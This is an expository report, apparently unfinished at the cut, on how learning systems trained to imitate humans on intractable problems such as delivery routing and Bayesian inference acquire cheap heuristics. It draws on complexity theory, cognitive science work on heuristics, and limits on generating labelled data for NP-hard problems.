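# Intractable training targets and the heuristics learners substitute for them

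## The ideal function, the human data and the trained model

Many machine-learning systems learn by copying people. Their training data includes chess moves, medical diagnoses, translations and essays, and much of it consists of attempts at problems that nobody can solve exactly. A chess player, for example, looks for the best move and settles for a good one. When neither the people nor the model can feasibly compute the right answer, the model may have to learn a rule that takes less computation. Even if that rule works on the recorded cases, it may not work on others.

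Parcel delivery is a useful first example because the best route has an exact definition. Suppose a company has employed the same dispatcher for fifteen years. Every morning she receives a list of addresses and writes down the order in which a van will visit them before it returns to the depot. The company has kept every list and route, and now it wants a model that does her job. This example involves four functions that map lists of addresses to routes, and people often confuse them.

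The *ideal function* gives the shortest route for every list of addresses, however much computation that takes. The dispatcher instead uses a *human procedure*, which is shaped throughout by limits of time and memory. She sorts the addresses into neighbourhoods, connects the neighbourhoods, fixes whatever looks ugly on the map, and stops when the driver has finished loading. The *training target* is the function that would minimize the company's training loss on the training distribution, which is the mix of mornings that the records come from. The *learned function* is the mapping that the model computes after training.

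On a morning with six addresses, all four may agree, but with sixty, her route is probably somewhat too long. She may also have habits that have nothing to do with difficulty. For example, she might still send the vans around the north bridge years after the council reopened it, and the records would include that detour too.

### What a training loss selects

Supervised training uses pairs of an input $x$ (the morning's addresses) and a label $y$ (the route she wrote down). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. A loss function measures how far the model's output for $x$ is from $y$, and an optimization procedure changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the data. When the labels are a person's recorded actions, researchers call this imitation learning. The loss doesn't take the route's length into account, so a route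 shorter than hers counts as an error, just as a longer one does.

Models that choose among separate options mostly train on log loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose that on mornings with the same list the dispatcher sends the van first to the bakery 70% of the time and first to the hospital 30% of the time, and that the shortest route begins at the hospital. If the model gives the bakery probability $p$, its expected loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. This is smallest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave the hospital, the start of the shortest route, a probability of 0.99 would have $p = 0.01$ and a loss of 3.23. For any set of options, expected log loss is the entropy of the human choices, which the model cannot change, plus a term that is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human frequencies.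 The training target is therefore the dispatcher's distribution of choices, including her mistakes.

For numerical outputs the usual choice is squared loss, and there the target is an average. For a fixed input and a prediction $c$,

$$E[(y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (E[y \mid x]-c)^2,$$

and only the second term depends on $c$, so the best prediction is the mean label. This can be an answer that nobody ever gave. If a restaurant takes deliveries only before eight or after four, and the dispatcher schedules it at 7:00 on half the days and at 17:00 on the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared loss is noon.

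If the company had instead scored each proposed route by the kilometres driven, the loss would have been lowest at the ideal function. The model might still have been unable to reach that minimum. The loss also sets no target for lists that never occur in the training distribution, since any output there leaves it unchanged. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that in practice training data determine a model's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain, and that infinitely many functions fit the data equally well. Which one the model acquires depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some of those functions rather than others.

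When the trained model produces a bad route, the company has to consider three possible causes. The labels may have been wrong, as with the bridge, and someone has to correct the records. The records may not have determined how to route a list like this one, in which case records from more varied mornings would help. Or finding the shortest route may have required too much computation, and then neither cleaner labels nor more data will produce it.

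### How hard the shortest route is

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of computing steps grows with the size $n$ of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that on every input the number of steps is at most a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route under 80 km?" belongs to NP, because anyone given such a route can add up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard.

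Checking that a route is under 80 km is much easier than checking that no shorter route exists, and nobody knows a quick general method for the second task. The company therefore cannot easily pick out from its records the mornings when the dispatcher chose the shortest route.

The gap between polynomial and exponential growth opens fast:

| $n$ | $n^2$ steps | $2^n$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps at a billion a second |
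|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |

It is still an open question, known as P versus NP, whether NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post of 3 December by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has fallen. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof would have to show, among much else, that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails on such problems. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP, and quote another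 complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof "is not far". His optimism followed the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the field had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Because P ≠ NP remains unproven, everything below that depends on it is conditional.

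The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables, $n$. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, so older statements need adjusting. For example, AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives exponential time as the general running time of exact Bayesian inference on a network of related facts, which is the ideal function for anyone weighing mixed evidence. We can now say only that this inference generally takes more than polynomial time if P ≠ NP, which is what "intractable" means in the rest of this report.

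Two features of these results limit what they imply about a trained model. The first is that NP-hardness is a worst-case property. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but these may be inputs that no dispatcher ever sees. For a company whose customers all live along a single valley road, routing is easy because the driver can go to the far end and deliver on the way. Average-case hardness is the stronger property that no efficient algorithm succeeds on most inputs drawn from some stated distribution. Cryptography depends on it, because a cipher that resists attack only for a few rare keys is useless. NP-hardness alone does not establish average-case hardness, and Fortnow allows in his post that P ≠ NP could be true even if neural nets work fine on the problems people care about.

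The other limit is that all these results are asymptotic, describing growth as $n$ increases without bound, so they have no direct bearing on any one input size. At a fixed size there are only finitely many inputs (given addresses of bounded length), and in principle a table could list the answer to each. More practically, the Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method that takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps, would solve a 20-stop round in under half a second at a billion steps a second, whereas trying every order at a billion orders a second would take about 77 years. The ideal function can therefore be computed quickly at this size, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

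The new 3-SAT results are an extreme case in the other direction. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a subexponential algorithm at about the same time, refuting the well-known exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it runs plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. It is therefore no faster than exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

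For a trained model, the question is usually whether it can compute the ideal function at particular problem sizes with a particular amount of computation. It may be unable to do so even when the function is tractable, and it may be able to when the function is intractable.

### Settling for nearly the shortest

The company would accept a route a few percent longer than the shortest one, so it may not need an exact solution. An approximation algorithm comes with a guarantee that holds on every input, for instance that its route is never more than twice as long as the shortest. Hardness of approximation is the study of which guarantees are NP-hard to achieve.

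Vertex cover and Max-Cut have become the standard examples. In vertex cover, the task is to post wardens at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a warden on at least one end. A simple method picks any unguarded street, posts wardens at both ends, and repeats until every street is guarded. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so even the best solution needs a separate warden for each, and the method uses at most twice the minimum. In Max-Cut, the task might be to divide parcels between two vans so that as many incompatible pairs as possible travel apart. A method by Goemans and Williamson, which uses semidefinite programming, guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum.

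For years, the evidence that nobody could improve on these figures rested on Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one allows only one value for the other. The conjecture holds that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied at once from games in which hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) puts this more loosely, saying that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

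OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, even slightly beating semidefinite programming is NP-hard for a whole range of optimization problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists direct proofs, which do not use unique games, that guaranteeing more than the Goemans–Williamson share for Max-Cut is NP-hard and that guaranteeing any factor below two for vertex cover is too. Fortnow (2026) judges in *Open No More* that none of this brought P versus NP itself closer to a solution.

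The thresholds differ a great deal from problem to problem. The known barrier for vertex cover is far lower if no junction has more than three streets. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) gives the factor as 145/144, so this rules out only a guarantee of coming within about 0.7% of the best. These are also worst-case results, so a model could do much better than 0.878 on every Max-Cut problem it is given.

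A simple method finds a delivery round at most twice as long as the shortest one, provided that distances are the same in both directions and a detour through a third stop is never shorter than going direct. The first step is to find the shortest set of links that connects all the stops, called a minimum spanning tree. This tree is no longer than the shortest round trip, because removing one leg from that trip leaves a set of links that still connects every stop. Walking around the tree uses each link twice, so the walk is at most twice as long as the shortest round trip, and skipping stops already visited cannot make it longer. The computation takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ stops.

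### Inexact, shortcut, failure

This spanning-tree method is a *heuristic*, a rule that takes little compute and gives good outputs on some inputs without computing the ideal function. A *shortcut* is a heuristic that relies on a cue correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The term is useful only when someone can name the cue, but people use it loosely, often after the fact. An input is *off-distribution* if it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. AISI complains that most explanations of off-distribution failure are loose shortcut stories told after the model has failed.

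In these terms, the worry about training on intractable problems consists of three questions: whether the learned function must be inexact, whether it must be a shortcut, and whether it must fail off-distribution.

If P ≠ NP and a model's computation grows only polynomially with the number of stops, the model will miss the shortest delivery route on some lists, provided the lists can be of any length. Strictly, the assumption has to be slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, because training can do an enormous amount of work in advance and store the results in the weights. The stronger assumption is that no polynomial-size network solves the problem, no matter how its weights were found.

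The other two answers do not follow. Suppose that the depot and every customer in the dispatcher's records are on one circular road, and that vans can drive in straight lines. The shortest route visits the stops in order around the circle, and the dispatcher recorded that route. Sorting the stops by compass bearing from the centre of town reproduces her routes perfectly. So does the spanning-tree method, if the walk starts at one end of the tree. Both rules take little computation and have the same loss on her records, though neither is guaranteed to find the shortest route on every map.

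Suppose a town has two ring roads, one 10 km from the centre and one 2 km, each with twelve evenly spaced stops, staggered between the rings. The bearing rule makes the van zigzag between the rings on all 24 legs, for a route of 194 km. Driving round one ring and then the other takes about 85 km. With a hundred stops on each ring, the zigzag exceeds 1,600 km, while the ring-by-ring route stays under 92 km. The bearing rule is a shortcut because it relies on a cue that matched the right order in the old town but does not match it here, and there is no limit to how badly it can do. The spanning-tree method produces a route of at most 153 km in the 24-stop town, and never more than twice the shortest route in any town. A manager might still call 153 km a failure, but the failure is bounded and does not come from a cue that stopped working.

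A shortcut can work on some unfamiliar inputs. If a town has a single ring ten times as large as any in the records, with five times as many stops, the bearing rule will still find the shortest route because it doesn't rely on the ring's size or the number of stops.

Intractability alone therefore does not determine which of the two rules a model would learn from the dispatcher's records. Both rules fit the records perfectly, so the result depends on the model's inductive bias, and the company could not tell from the training loss which rule the model had learned. It could find out by testing the model on one morning's deliveries in the two-ring town.

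## How people handle problems they cannot solve exactly

The dispatcher cannot find the shortest route through sixty stops before the van has to leave, but she writes down a fairly good one every morning. Her procedure produced the company's records, so what a model can learn from them depends on that procedure. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to describe such procedures, mostly using tasks that look easier than routing, such as judging which of two cities is larger or how likely a patient is to be ill.

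### Why exact inference and planning are intractable

Weighing mixed evidence has an exact solution, Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$,

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule adds up the probabilities of all the ways the data could have come about. A doctor considering a single disease adds two terms, one for the patient having it and one for the patient not having it. With thirty conditions that can occur in any combination, there are $2^{30}$ terms, about a billion.

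A problem that involves a long sum isn't necessarily hard, because there may be a quicker way to get the total, and there often is when most of the facts have no bearing on one another. But if P ≠ NP, no quick method works in general, which can be proved using 3-SAT. If a fair coin decides whether each variable in a 3-SAT formula is true, the probability that the formula comes out true is the fraction of settings that satisfy it, which is above zero exactly when some setting does. A polynomial-time method for exact inference would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. So would a method that got every probability right only to within a factor of a thousand, because it would still have to return zero when the probability is zero and a positive number otherwise. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) list related results in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*.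 Finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is guaranteed to come close to it in probability or in content.

Optimal planning means choosing the sequence of actions with the best outcome. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences. Optimal planning is NP-hard because it includes the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest route for a delivery round. People nevertheless plan and weigh evidence all day, often within seconds.

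### Simple rules fitted to an environment

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough instead of calculating which is best. Someone looking for a flat, for example, might take the first one below a certain rent. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the environment as one blade and the person's computing abilities as the other. A rule that looks crude by itself may work well in the environment where people use it.

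The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned this idea into exact procedures. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes a rule called take-the-best for deciding which of two cities has more inhabitants. Someone who recognizes only one of the cities chooses that one. Someone who recognizes both goes through a list of cues, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, starting with the most valid. They stop at the first cue on which only one city has a positive value, and choose that city. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, among pairs in which only one city has the feature. For German cities with more than 100,000 people, the soccer cue has a validity of 87%.

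Gigerenzer and Goldstein work through a pair of cities, a and b, about which a person knows the following:

| Cue | Validity | City a | City b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Cue 1 | 0.90 | positive | negative |
| Cue 2 | 0.80 | unknown | positive |
| Cue 3 | 0.70 | negative | positive |
| Cue 4 | 0.60 | unknown | negative |
| Cue 5 | 0.51 | unknown | unknown |

Take-the-best stops at cue 1 and picks city a. Tallying counts positive values, including recognition, and picks city b by three points to two. Weighting each point by its validity also favours b, by 2.3 to 1.7. If negative values count as minus one, the cities tie at one point each, and adding validity weights then puts a ahead by 1.0 to 0.8. These rules are all sensible and take little computation, but they disagree about the same pair of cities. A record of someone's answers can therefore help show which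 rule the person used, if it includes pairs like this one.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the accuracy of take-the-best by simulating people with 504 different states of knowledge, 500 people in each, and giving everyone all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities. The rule got up to about 77% of the pairs right and matched or beat every competing method, including multiple regression. It did best when people did not recognize all the cities, because recognition is a useful cue and someone who has heard of every city cannot use it.

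Take-the-best decides on the most important cue that separates the options. Whether this works depends on the cues' relative weights, which the rule does not check. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so the rule always gives the same answer as adding everything up. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the second and third cues together outweigh the other two, so the rule is wrong whenever both oppose the first.

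Take-the-best also relies on someone having already ordered the cues by validity. Computing the validities of nine cues over 3,403 pairs takes 30,627 comparisons, but each decision then needs only a few look-ups.

### Putting a price on thinking

A catalogue of simple rules doesn't predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to derive the rule from the person's limits. Their starting point is *bounded optimality*, an idea from AI research: the best program for a machine is the one that performs at least as well as any other program that the machine could run. For a brain $B$ in an environment $E$, the best heuristic is

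$$h^{*}(s_0,B,E)=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\mid h,s_0,B,E\big]\Big).$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out, $s_0$ is what the person observes and believes at the start, and $u$ is the value of the result. The cost depends on the time $t_h$ the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ it uses, and the value $\lambda$ of using those resources for something else.

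Suppose the dispatcher can join up neighbourhoods in 5 minutes and get a route of 90 km, or spend 40 minutes and get one of 84 km. If a kilometre costs €0.50 and a minute of her time costs €0.40, the quick method costs €47 and the careful one €58, so the quick method is resource-rational even though its route is longer. If the van will drive the same round on 200 mornings, the careful method saves €600 in driving for an extra €14 of her time, so it becomes the resource-rational choice.

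Choosing the best heuristic looks like another hard optimization problem, possibly harder than the original. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution, development and a lifetime of learning have mostly solved it already, so people do not have to solve it when they make a decision. A second version of their formula replaces the true environment with the information these processes have gathered about it. People's heuristics should then suit the situations they and their ancestors have met, which may differ from the one they are in.

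Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to tell how closely people fit the formula, and that imperfect learning should produce imperfect heuristics. They cite a study of quick perceptual judgments in which people gathered more evidence than the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy required. Their method has a weakness as a theory because when a prediction fails, the researcher may revise the assumed costs and operations and try again. A model that fits only after several revisions has passed a weaker test than one that predicted the behaviour in advance.

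### Whether an intractable function describes anyone

Many psychological theories define a capacity by its ideal function. For example, a theory might say that people infer the most probable cause of what they see, but that they use heuristics to do it because exact inference is intractable. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that the claim about heuristics contradicts the theory. Let $f$ be the intractable function and $f_H$ the function that the heuristic computes. The two differ on some inputs, and for each such input $i$ the theory predicts both $f(i)$ and $f_H(i)$, so any observation that confirms one prediction refutes the other. If people use the heuristic, $f_H$ rather than $f$ describes what they compute.

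If P ≠ NP and $f$ is NP-hard, a polynomial-time heuristic for $f$ must err on infinitely many inputs. If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those in a table and use the heuristic for everything else, which would give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for $f$. The errors could still all lie on inputs larger than anyone will ever encounter.

Van Rooij and colleagues reject another reply, that the heuristic's output may always resemble the ideal one. Their argument can be applied to delivery routes. Suppose a quick method always gave a route that differed from a shortest route in at most five legs. One could then remove every set of five legs, reconnect the pieces in every possible way, and keep the shortest result, which would be a shortest route. With 60 stops this means trying about two billion routes, but the number grows only polynomially with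 the number of stops, so the procedure would solve the travelling salesman problem in polynomial time. The spanning-tree method guarantees a route at most twice as long as the shortest, but no polynomial-time method, including this one, can guarantee a route that closely resembles a shortest one.

It also doesn't help to suppose that people have a toolbox of heuristics and that, for every input, at least one of them gives the right answer. The person would still have to pick out that answer, and a quick way of doing so would again give a quick algorithm for $f$. Satisficing, or settling for a "good enough" answer, doesn't automatically help either. For example, finding a route under 80 km is in general as hard as finding the shortest one.

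The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have defended intractable theories by arguing that people only behave *as if* they calculated the best behaviour. A bird's wing is close to what an aerodynamic calculation would recommend, though no bird does the calculation. Likewise, they write, "people do not need to calculate their optimal behavior functions" to behave well. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things "as if" might mean and reject them all. The behaviour might come from physical processes other than computation, but nobody has shown that any physical system solves NP-hard problems efficiently. It might come from unconscious processes, but NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, conscious or not. If "as if" means that people use heuristics, the contradiction returns, and if it means approximation with a guarantee, that is usually intractable too.

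The remaining possibility is that evolution or learning did the computing in advance, as training does in machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that people can deal with an unlimited variety of sentences, scenes and arguments, and no process could have stored an answer to each. Precomputation can still help a great deal by finding a good rule, as when someone works out the order of cues for take-the-best, but the rule computes a different function from $f$.

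Van Rooij's *tractable cognition thesis* generalizes this view. It holds that human cognitive capacities are functions that people can compute in realistic time, so a theory that assigns them an intractable function needs revision. The revision may be small. The earlier task of posting wardens so that every street has one on at least one end is NP-hard in general, but easy if ten wardens are enough. Any unguarded street needs a warden at one end or the other, so trying both ends each time leads to at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, however large the town is. A person who only meets towns like that might solve the problem exactly. On those towns she would be indistinguishable from someone who could solve it everywhere, but van Rooij and colleagues point out that on other towns her behaviour would have to depart from the ideal on infinitely many inputs.

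The ideal function is still useful for measuring people's errors, because the argument is about which function people compute, not which answers are best. One can often put a limit on an answer's error without computing the ideal answer. For example, if the minimum spanning tree for a delivery van's stops is 70 km long, no round trip can be shorter than 70 km, so an 84 km route is at most 20% longer than the shortest one. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves accept that an intractable function can serve as a working hypothesis until researchers find the one people compute.

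If the thesis is right, the dispatcher's records come from a tractable function that resembles an intractable one on ordinary mornings. The same goes for chess moves and diagnoses. A model trained to copy them has a target that a brain computed in seconds or minutes, so intractability alone does not prevent the model from reaching it. The model may still fail because the human procedure needs more steps than the model can take for one answer, particularly if people worked on the problem for weeks or used computers. A function that is easy to compute can also be infeasible to learn from examples, and some researchers argue that human-like cognition is infeasible to learn this way.

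### Learning to infer

In both take-the-best and resource-rational analysis, most of the hard work happens before the decision. *Amortized inference* is a specific proposal about how that work gets done. The learner acquires a mapping from questions to answers, often called a recognition model, and uses it instead of calculating each answer from scratch. If the mapping has limited capacity, training will make it accurate on common questions by sacrificing accuracy on rare ones.

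Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman used this idea in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020) to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some experiments (base-rate neglect) and too little weight to new evidence in others (conservatism). A consistent bias in one direction cannot account for both errors.

A small calculation shows how a limited learner could make either error. In terms of log-odds, Bayes' rule is simple addition: the correct answer is $r+s$, where $r$ is the prior log-odds of the hypothesis and $s$ is the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Let the learner's answer be $w r+(1-w)s$, so that it has a total weight of one to divide between the two. (This is a crude stand-in for limited capacity, since the correct answer needs a weight of one on each.) If $r$ and $s$ vary independently around zero across the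 training questions, with variances $V_r$ and $V_s$, the average squared error is

$$(1-w)^2V_r+w^2V_s,$$

which is smallest at $w=V_r/(V_r+V_s)$. The learner gives more weight to whichever source varied more in training.

Suppose that one learner trained on questions with $V_r=4$ and $V_s=1$, and another on questions with the variances swapped. The first puts a weight of 0.8 on the prior, and the second puts 0.8 on the evidence. Both then estimate the probability that a patient is ill after testing positive for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, where a positive result is nine times as likely in the ill as in the healthy. The correct answer is 8.3%. The first learner answers 4%, which is conservatism, and the second answers 70%, which is base-rate neglect. Every training label was correct, and the training questions, if normally distributed, included every combination of prior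 and evidence. The errors come entirely from limited capacity and from how common each kind of question was.

Dasgupta and colleagues' theory has the same structure, with a richer recognition model in place of the two weights. They also ran a new experiment and found that they could control whether people underreacted to the prior or to the evidence by changing the distribution of questions people saw. This supports the theory more strongly than a fit to older studies, because those studies differed in many ways besides their questions.

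### Which heuristic a limited network acquires

Researchers can also train a limited learner and see which heuristic emerges. Binz, Gershman and colleagues did this in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, using choices between two options that each had four numerical attributes. In each task, a hidden set of weights determined how the attributes affected the outcome. The learner made ten choices and found out after each one which option was better. The weights then changed for the next task. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one choice to the next, on many of these tasks. It learned a procedure for estimating new weights from a few examples, a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

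Their training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}-\log p(c_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},\lambda_t,\Theta)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\Theta;\Lambda)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big].$$

The first part is the log loss on the correct choices $c$, given the attribute differences $x$ and the network's current estimate $\lambda_t$ of the task's weights. The second part is a complexity penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution $q$ over the network's own parameters $\Theta$ is from a simple default $p$, under which most connections are absent. This divergence can be read as the number of bits needed to store the procedure. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per bit, so with $\beta=0$ the objective does not favor simpler procedures.

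Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments. In the first, the attributes always appeared in order of importance, but a high value could be good or bad. With the penalty, the network relied almost entirely on the first attribute, a one-reason rule much like take-the-best. In the second, high values were always good but the order of importance was unknown, and the network weighted all four attributes about equally. In the third, neither the order nor whether high values were good was given, and the network weighted several attributes unequally, which matched no familiar heuristic. Networks without the penalty leaned towards the two heuristics early in a task but moved away from them as evidence came in, so the environment alone was not enough to produce a stable heuristic.

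These rules can predict well while leaving a learner little to estimate. Binz and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution. If the attributes were independent (in the study they were partly correlated), the most important of four would account on average for about 62% of the predictable variation in outcomes. A learner that knows which attribute this is has only one weight to estimate. If all the weights are known to be positive, adding up the attributes captures about 73%, with nothing to estimate. Without either kind of information, both shortcuts fall to 25%, and a more complex procedure becomes worth storing.

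They then gave the same tasks to students at the University of Marburg, as a sports competition between aliens:

| What participants knew | Participants | Correct choices | Best description of their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four attributes | 28 | 68% | single attribute, for 23 of 28 |
| Direction of four attributes | 24 | 74% | equal weighting, for all 24 |
| Neither, with two attributes | 27 | 72% | the penalized network, for 22 of 27 |

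The counts in the first two rows leave out the penalized network, whose predictions in those rows are mostly the same as the heuristic's. When Binz and colleagues included the network and pooled all participants, it described the choices in each study better than any alternative. One reason was that its penalty could differ from person to person. People whose choices fitted a larger penalty also answered faster.

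These results are impressive because the theory predicted a different strategy for each condition and most people used it. Earlier experiments had found little sign of one-reason decisions when information was free. The studies do have limits. The samples were small, and the third study used only two attributes because many participants in a four-attribute version performed at or near chance. The penalty applies to storing the procedure and not to the time taken to run it, which is the more familiar limit on human thought. People also did not improve from one task to the next, which Binz and colleagues take as a sign that they had acquired their strategies before the experiment. The studies do not show which earlier experiences produced these strategies, whereas the networks' training tasks are known because the experimenters chose them.

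*Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) had earlier applied the same method to a problem that involves planning. It used records of 44 people who repeatedly chose between two options with unknown average rewards, and so had to decide when to explore and when to stick with the option that looked better. Networks trained under a range of penalties produced a range of exploration strategies. For 42 of the 44 people, these networks explained the choices much better than a rule of always preferring the option with the higher estimated reward. However, some groups of people had no close counterpart among the networks.

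### Errors that follow the training questions

The same reasoning applies to any learner whose capacity is too small for the ideal function, whether a student, a dispatcher or a neural network. Training allocates that capacity to whatever most reduces error on the questions that occur, and on other questions the learner errs in a predictable direction. For example, a rule that weights four attributes equally can work when higher values are always better. If two of the attributes reverse, the rule will do no better than chance on average, and its errors will be systematic because it will still rank options higher for scoring high on those two attributes.

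In the Bayesian example, the learner that trained on varied priors has an average squared error of 0.80 on its own mix of questions and 2.60 on the other learner's mix. It underweights the evidence in the same way on both, but the evidence matters more in the other learner's mix. Someone who looked only at its training errors could have predicted which way it would go wrong, though perhaps not that the average squared error would more than triple.

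The prediction holds only if the capacity limit constrains the learner. A learner that could put full weight on both the prior and the evidence would learn to add them correctly from either mix of questions, so it would have no error to carry over to the other mix.

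## What data made by people can teach about a hard problem

Even a model with all the capacity it needs depends on examples that someone has to produce and label. If the problem is NP-hard, the labeler faces the same difficulty the model was supposed to overcome. Suppose the delivery company wants a model to determine whether a list of addresses has a route under 80 km. Finding one such route is enough to justify a "yes" label, but a "no" label is safe only if the labeler knows that no such route exists.

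### What a quick generator leaves out

To get millions of examples, a programmer might write a generator that draws random lists of addresses and runs two quick checks on each. If a heuristic finds a round trip under 80 km, the generator labels the list "yes". If the minimum spanning tree is 80 km or longer, it labels the list "no", because no round trip can be shorter than the tree. It discards all other lists.

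All the labels are correct, but the discarded lists are the ones for which the quick checks could not determine the answer, such as one with a 70 km tree and a best known route of 84 km. A model can match every label by answering "yes" whenever the tree is shorter than 80 km. That rule gives the wrong answer on a discarded list with a 70 km tree and a shortest route of 82 km.

A better generator would discard fewer lists, but *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that no efficient generator can produce every correctly labelled example if NP ≠ coNP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For delivery routes, NP ≠ coNP implies that some true "no" answers have no short proof. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and is unproven, though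 complexity theorists commonly accept it.

The proof uses the generator's random choices. A randomized program is an ordinary program that also reads a string of coin flips, $r$, and anyone who knows $r$ can reproduce its output. An efficient generator takes a polynomial number of steps, so it reads at most polynomially many flips. Suppose it outputs a list $x$ with the label "no". Since the generator never mislabels anything, running it again on the same $r$ and getting the same output proves that $x$ has no route under 80 km. This makes $r$ a short, checkable proof, which complexity theorists call a certificate. Someone who has only $x$ may not know which $r$ to try, but the definitions of NP and coNP require only that a certificate exists.

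If the generator could produce every list, every "no" would have a certificate. The routing question would then belong to coNP, and because every problem in NP translates to it, NP and coNP would be the same class. So if NP ≠ coNP, the generator misses some lists. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

The coin flips also limit how hard the generator's examples can be. They certify both its "yes" and its "no" labels, so the task of labelling its output is in NP ∩ coNP, the set of problems that belong to both classes. This task is easier than the original one in the sense that a quick way to translate every list into one the generator can produce, without changing the answer, would again let the coin flips certify every "no". Yehuda and colleagues extend both results to all NP-hard yes-or-no problems.

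For some problems, the instances that an efficient generator has to miss all have the same answer. In 3-SAT, they are all unsatisfiable, because a programmer can generate any satisfiable formula by choosing a setting of the variables and then choosing only clauses that the setting satisfies.

The theorem does not establish what share of inputs is missing. For an NP-hard problem on which nearly all inputs are easy, the share could be tiny. Yehuda and colleagues also describe a case at the opposite extreme, built from a set of bit strings that quick programs almost never produce. The correct answer for a longer string is its first bit, flipped if the remaining bits form a member of this set. Any quick generator then produces data that a model can label almost perfectly by reading only the first bit. They argue in an appendix that quick programs rarely hit the set, but they do not argue that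 it is NP-hard, as their theorem requires, so the example is safer as an illustration than as a proof.

### A network that learned its generator's habits

Yehuda and colleagues used a problem about database queries to test what such a bias can do to a trained model. One query is contained in another if every result of the first is also a result of the second, whatever the database holds. For example, "customers who bought bread and milk" is contained in "customers who bought bread". When queries consist of many conditions linked by shared variables, deciding containment is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

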